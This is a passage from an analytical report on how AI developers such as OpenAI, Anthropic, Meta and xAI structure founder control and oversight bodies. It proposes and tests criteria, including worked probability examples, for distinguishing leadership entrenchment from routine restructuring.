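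The failure of DeepMind's talks with Alphabet about independence did not weaken an oversight body, because the proposed structure never existed. It didn't entrench DeepMind's leaders either, since Alphabet can still dismiss Hassabis. Independence might have made him harder to remove. Whether it would have made the public safer depends on who would have governed DeepMind and whether they could have overruled its founders. OpenAI's experience suggests that a nonprofit structure alone wouldn't have been enough.

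### What Meta's board can do

Meta also has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares. They give him 61% of the votes, though he owns only about 13% of the company, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the text of a 2026 shareholder proposal.

Meta's directors have the ordinary powers of a board. They can ask for safety tests, refuse to fund a data center, order executives to postpone a model, or dismiss Zuckerberg. But he can vote them out, and their replacements could rehire him and release the model. In practice, the directors can therefore influence him only by persuading him or by embarrassing him through resignation. Resigning could have some effect, particularly if several directors left over the same decision and explained why.

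Meta's directors also have no public mission to enforce. A director who wanted to withhold a profitable model would have to argue that releasing it would be bad for Meta, for example because of lawsuits or new regulation. Directors will often be able to make that argument, but it is weakest when most of the harm would fall on people who can't sue the company.

Meta's shareholders can put questions about AI to a vote. Proposals at the 2026 annual meeting included a report on risks from the company's use of data for AI and a move to one vote per share, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). The board opposed all the shareholders' proposals, and Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that they failed.

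Those defeats are weak evidence of what the other shareholders wanted. Meta (2026) counted about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at the meeting, which gave Class B 66% of the votes present and Class A 34%. Suppose a proposal for a report on AI risks got 25% of the votes and every Class B vote went against it. Nearly three-quarters of the Class A votes must then have been in favor, but the published result would still be a defeat by three to one. This is why some investors want Meta to publish results for each class separately.

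PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* recommends phasing out the company's unequal voting rights within about seven years, which would give Zuckerberg time to prepare, but he has enough votes to defeat the proposal every year.

### Level of control and change in control

| Developer | What changed | Who had to consent | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Lost public benefit status in 2024; became part of SpaceX in 2026 | Probably xAI's shareholders for the status; for the merger, companies that Musk controlled | No announcement about the status; SpaceX's prospectus sets out Musk's control in detail |
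| Google DeepMind | Failed to gain independence in 2021; combined with Google Brain in 2023 | Alphabet | Press reports of the failed talks; no list of the first ethics board's members |
| Meta | No recent change to Zuckerberg's majority | Zuckerberg, for any proposal to reduce it | His voting power and the risks to investors, but not votes by share class |

SpaceX has the most extreme governance terms of the three. It has also disclosed them most fully, because securities law required it to. Disclosure helps regulators decide whether to act, but doesn't give anyone the power to overrule Musk.

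This report defines entrenchment and weakening of oversight as changes, so someone who watched only for them could badly misjudge these companies. If a watchdog deducted a point each time an AI developer weakened an oversight body, OpenAI would lose points for narrowing its nonprofit's control, Anthropic would lose one for the condition on the Trust's fourth seat, and Meta would lose none. Yet the directors Anthropic's Trust chooses on its own need only one more vote to dismiss the chief executive, while even a unanimous Meta board couldn't make Zuckerberg's dismissal last against his wishes.

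Such a score would also reward founders for never sharing power, because those who set up a trust would attract criticism each time they trimmed its powers. Other founders might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to create an oversight body.

The current level of control doesn't show how a company's governance has changed, which also matters. Employees, donors and regulators may have relied on a promise that a company later withdraws, even if the company remains better governed than Meta. A series of small changes can also show where a company is heading well before its leaders have full control. And a change in one measure can hide a change in another. SpaceX's listing, for example, slightly reduced Musk's voting power but also made it impossible to dismiss him without his consent.

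## Tests that separate entrenchment from routine change

The important change in SpaceX's listing was to the rule for dismissing Musk, so his share of the votes was a poor way to judge it. Other restructurings are just as hard to judge by a single measure. Asking eight questions together should give a better answer, but the questions are based on argument and a few well-documented cases, and nobody has checked how often they lead to the wrong conclusion.

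Some published scorecards cover related questions. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell's entrenchment index counts rules that protect managers from investors, so it would not count a trust's loss of a board seat. The *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain's ratings mainly measure whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general. A company could keep all such promises while its leaders became harder to remove.

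### Who gains power

The power to dismiss the leader deserves the most attention, because whoever holds it can influence everything else the leader does. A restructuring moves this power if it changes whose agreement a dismissal needs. Indirect powers count too. Anthropic's Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit notes, so a change to the Trust's board seats matters as much as a change to the dismissal rule. Counting votes doesn't capture outside pressure. OpenAI's board had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but still had to take him back. The count is still useful because employees and investors can demand a dismissal or undo one, but only someone with the legal power can carry it out.

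Leaders who propose a change often understand its effects better than anyone else, and if they gain from it, they have a reason to present it as harmless. The gain may be money. Transformer recounts September 2024 news reports that Altman was planning both to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and to take billions of dollars in equity. The gain may also be mainly control, as with Anthropic's Class F share. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and each can keep a say over the share after giving away as much as 98%, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

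Asking whether leaders gain from a change helps identify entrenchment only when nobody else shares the gain, as with a special vote that benefits only the people who cast it. Leaders also gain from most good decisions, since successful companies pay them more, but other people share gains such as a higher share price, which benefits every shareholder.

A change that takes one power from an overseer may be routine if it gives the overseer another of about equal strength. Comparing powers is difficult because a veto and a board seat have no common unit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's majority of board seats, because the two are not shares of the same vote.

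One test is to imagine a particular dispute and ask whether the overseer could still win it. If a chief executive insisted on releasing a dangerous model, the OpenAI Foundation's shares would not help, but the safety committee's power to halt the release would. The answer depends on the dispute, so it is better to try several. In a dispute over lobbying, where profit is now a consideration, the Foundation is probably weaker than it was before the recapitalization.

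### Whether anyone could object

A body that freely agrees to give up a power may have a good reason, such as never having used it or having used it badly. Agreement is much weaker evidence of a good reason if refusing would have been disastrous. OpenAI's departing directors accepted the November 2023 settlement while most of the staff were threatening to leave. Consent is more convincing if the overseer had its own lawyers and could have refused without wrecking the company.

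But if overseers always had to consent, bad ones could block their own reform. Fried told Fortune that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever they wanted, "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". Seven American states had sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings over the dispute. This is a good reason to let somebody overrule an overseer, but not to let the company's leaders do it. The lack of an overseer's consent is a much weaker warning sign if a court or regulator made the decision.

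It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees consented to the new condition on their fourth board seat. If the condition counted as a material change, then under the rules Morley and colleagues describe, either the trustees must have accepted it or a supermajority of stockholders must have overruled them. It would be reassuring if the trustees accepted it freely and alarming if the stockholders overruled them.

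Timing is another clue. If an oversight body loses power soon after opposing a company's leaders, those leaders had a motive to weaken it, and other overseers may learn to keep quiet. But a clash can also reveal real defects that a well-run company would fix, so the test is whether the change addresses them. The OpenAI board's poor preparation in 2023 was a good reason to recruit more experienced directors, but a weaker reason for Altman's critics to leave.

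Outsiders can contest a change only if they hear about it in time. OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control was public for months before the company dropped it, which gave opponents time to petition the attorneys general. xAI never announced that it had given up its public benefit status, and Transformer still described it as a public benefit corporation 17 months later. Companies have good reasons to keep some plans confidential, such as unfinished negotiations with investors, but those reasons no longer apply once the terms are settled, so they can't explain xAI's later silence.

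Anthropic gave more warning of its Class F share. Press reports such as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described the founders' extra votes before the company published its plans. Then 24 days passed between the public filing and the listing, giving investors enough time to decide not to buy. People who would never own the shares had no vote on the plan, so more notice would have helped them only by giving them longer to pressure the company.

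### Whether a smaller change would have worked

Almost every restructuring has a business reason, so finding one is only weak evidence that the change is routine. A more useful test is whether a change that protected the leaders less would have met the same business need.

Anthropic's founders had a real problem because they had split their shares about equally and, as The Next Web points out, their combined stake would have given them only a limited voice among public shareholders. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together hold about a tenth of the company. They have about 240 million shares each, out of a total of roughly 17 billion, estimated from the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which are about 5% of the company. Extra votes with a fixed end date, as Bebchuk and Kastiel propose, would still have protected the founders from being outvoted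 in the early years.

The test needs some evidence that the company had a realistic alternative that would have weakened oversight less, because an outsider can always think of one and does not have to persuade investors to accept it. OpenAI supplied such evidence when it abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control and its investors stayed.

It also matters who can undo the change, because mistakes are less dangerous if someone who doesn't benefit from them can correct them. But good safeguards are often hard to undo too, so a test that simply favored reversible changes would penalize a company for giving its safety committee a permanent veto, even though the veto restrains the company's leaders. Permanence should count as a warning sign only when it gives the leaders power over everyone else.

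Outside shareholders can't undo the Class F share. It starts to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company takes the share back only after another 450 days. The share could therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth founder left. Until then, Class A holders decide the result of a vote only if the founders give no majority instruction, in which case the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

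### The tests applied to the main changes

In the table, "yes" always points toward entrenchment or weaker oversight. A question mark means the answer is unclear, and a dash means the question doesn't apply. The condition on the Trust's fourth seat has its own row because it affects the trustees, while the Class F share mainly affects other shareholders.

| Change | Dismissal power moved? | Leaders gained? | Consent not free? | No equal power in return? | Only leaders can undo it? | Followed a clash? | Milder change possible? | Too late to contest? | Main reason |
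|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board replacement, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | The board kept its legal powers, but most of the directors who had used them left |
| OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | No | The nonprofit would have lost control, which investors turned out not to require |
| OpenAI's recapitalization, October 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | The nonprofit kept a narrower control, which two attorneys general can help enforce |
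| Safety committee, September 2024 | No | No | – | No | No | No | – | Yes | The committee gained authority and Altman left it |
| Safety committee, October 2025 | No | No | – | No | No | No | – | No | The committee stayed with the nonprofit and kept its power to halt a release |
| Bank executives join OpenAI's boards, 2026 | No | ? | No | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | Three directors could block a dismissal before and after |
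| Anthropic's Class F share, 2026 | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Founders control three board seats and most shareholder votes for as long as enough of them stay |
| Condition on the Trust's fourth seat, 2026 | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | ? | No | Yes | No | The trustees can no longer choose a majority of the board alone |
| xAI gives up public benefit status, 2024 | No | Partly | ? | Yes | ? | No | ? | Yes | Musk lost a duty that nobody was enforcing, and xAI told nobody |

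Counting the yes answers to these tests would be misleading, because losing the power to dismiss matters far more than a late announcement. OpenAI, for example, announced its two bank executives only after choosing them, as companies normally do.

Robin Vince was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. OpenAI also cited both men's experience of leading global institutions, as Semana's *David Vélez, fundador de Nubank, llega a la junta directiva de OpenAI* reports. A possible listing explains why OpenAI Group would want them, but not why they also joined the board of the Foundation, which won't sell shares. If they had joined only OpenAI Group's board, the company would have had the same expertise and the Foundation would have been more independent.

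### How much a warning sign is worth

A sign that appears in most entrenching changes can be nearly useless for identifying them if it also appears in most routine ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies carry out 2,000 restructurings and 100 of them (5%) entrench the leaders.

In a set of 2,000 changes, 100 of them entrenching, leaders gain personally from 80 of the entrenching changes (80%) and 1,140 of the routine ones (60%). A change that benefits leaders personally therefore has a 6.6% probability of being entrenching (80 out of 1,220), barely more than the 5% probability for any change in the set.

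Now suppose that half of the entrenching changes but only 5% of the routine ones take the power to dismiss the leader away from a body that objects. This sign appears in 50 entrenching changes and 95 routine ones, so it raises the probability of entrenchment to about 34%. It misses half of the entrenching changes, but it is much more informative than personal gain because it is rare among routine ones.

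If the two signs are independent within each group, 40 entrenching changes and 57 routine ones have both, and the probability of entrenchment rises to about 41%. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 19, personal gain multiplies them by 80/60, and the loss of dismissal power multiplies them by 50/5, so they end at about 13 to 19.

In practice, the signs often share a cause. A stock market listing, for example, might both make the leaders richer and redistribute the votes. In the extreme case, the leaders gain every time the power to dismiss them moves. Then 50 entrenching changes and 95 routine ones have both signs, and the probability falls back to 34% because the second sign adds no information. The tests in the table also overlap. If leaders want a change for their own benefit, they are also likely to make it hard to undo.

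The starting figure matters as much as the signs. People seldom investigate restructurings at random, and if 20% of the ones they investigate were entrenching, both signs together would put the probability of entrenchment at about 77% instead of 41%. But if someone investigated a change only because the leaders gained from it, the 20% already reflects that sign, and applying it again would count the same evidence twice.

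### False alarms before a listing

A company preparing to go public usually creates new share classes, recruits directors who understand finance, and rewrites its charter, all within a few months. Several signs of entrenchment can therefore appear together for an ordinary reason.

Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that share classes with different rights have become more common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class, as did 41% of all companies that listed. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%. If every entrenching listing and half of the routine ones had more than one class, finding this structure would raise a 5% probability of entrenchment only to about 10%.

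A change can also look large without affecting an oversight body's power. On 17 September 2026, two months before the listing, Anthropic combined every 1,000 of the Trust's Class T shares into one, which left the Trust with a single share. The Trust's power to elect directors did not change, because that power belongs to the class as a whole and the Trust still held the entire class. Someone who tracked only the number of shares would have seen a 99.9% drop and could have mistaken it for a loss of power.

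A common practice isn't necessarily routine in the sense used here. If half of all technology founders made themselves impossible to outvote when their companies listed, that would still be entrenchment. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is good evidence that founder control doesn't quickly ruin investors, although the founders with the best prospects may be the ones who can demand extra votes. Three years is too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's concern, which is about what happens later.

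The best way to avoid mistaking routine change for entrenchment is to compare a company with others that are going public and focus on the terms most of them lack. Anthropic's extra votes for founders have many precedents, but the company told investors that its structure as a whole has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News. Going public therefore does little on its own to explain the company's more unusual terms.

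### Entrenchment that the tests miss

The tests work badly on a series of small, lawful steps. Suppose a safety committee has 30 days to review each model, and the company shortens that period by 10% every year. No single cut would be worth a public fight, but after seven years the committee would have only about 14 days.

A test for entrenchment should compare an overseer's powers with those it had on a fixed date, as well as those it had just before the latest change. The choice of date can reverse the result. In November 2023, Altman needed two other directors on his side to block his own dismissal. Just before the October 2025 recapitalization he needed four, and since then he has needed three. By this measure, he is harder to dismiss than he was just before the recapitalization, but easier to dismiss than he was in November 2023. Choosing the date in advance makes it harder to pick the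 comparison that suits one's argument.

Oversight can also weaken without any change to governing documents. For example, Anthropic's Trust left board seats unfilled for long periods. Lichtenberg reports that one of the Trust's own five seats was still empty in October 2026. A yearly list of vacancies and staff numbers would reveal such problems, which charters and bylaws don't show.

Some oversight bodies may be weak from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that a trust agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters didn't intend this. Tests that look only for changes would miss this weakness. When a company creates an overseer, it helps to ask what would happen if the overseer and the chief executive disagreed, and to check again whenever they do.

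### Leaders with sincere reasons

Entrenchment doesn't require bad motives. Anthropic's founders may sincerely believe they are the best people to protect the company's mission, and they may be right. But if they are wrong, they will be just as hard for other shareholders to outvote as founders who wanted control for selfish reasons.

Sincerity can even make leaders less willing to listen, since people who are sure of their mission may see critics as a threat to it. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The company had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Zuckerberg may have sincerely thought they were wrong. If they could have outvoted him, Meta might have acted sooner, though they might also have cared more about profit than he did.

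Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted a structure, rather than good intentions alone, to give its directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" for decisions that would affect people far beyond the company. The founders could answer that the Trust still provides this accountability and that the Class F share only stops investors from interfering.

One way to check that answer is to ask whom each change protects the leaders from. The Class F share protects founders from investors, which fits a fear that investors will push them to release unsafe models. The condition on the fourth seat protects them from the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, so that fear doesn't explain it.
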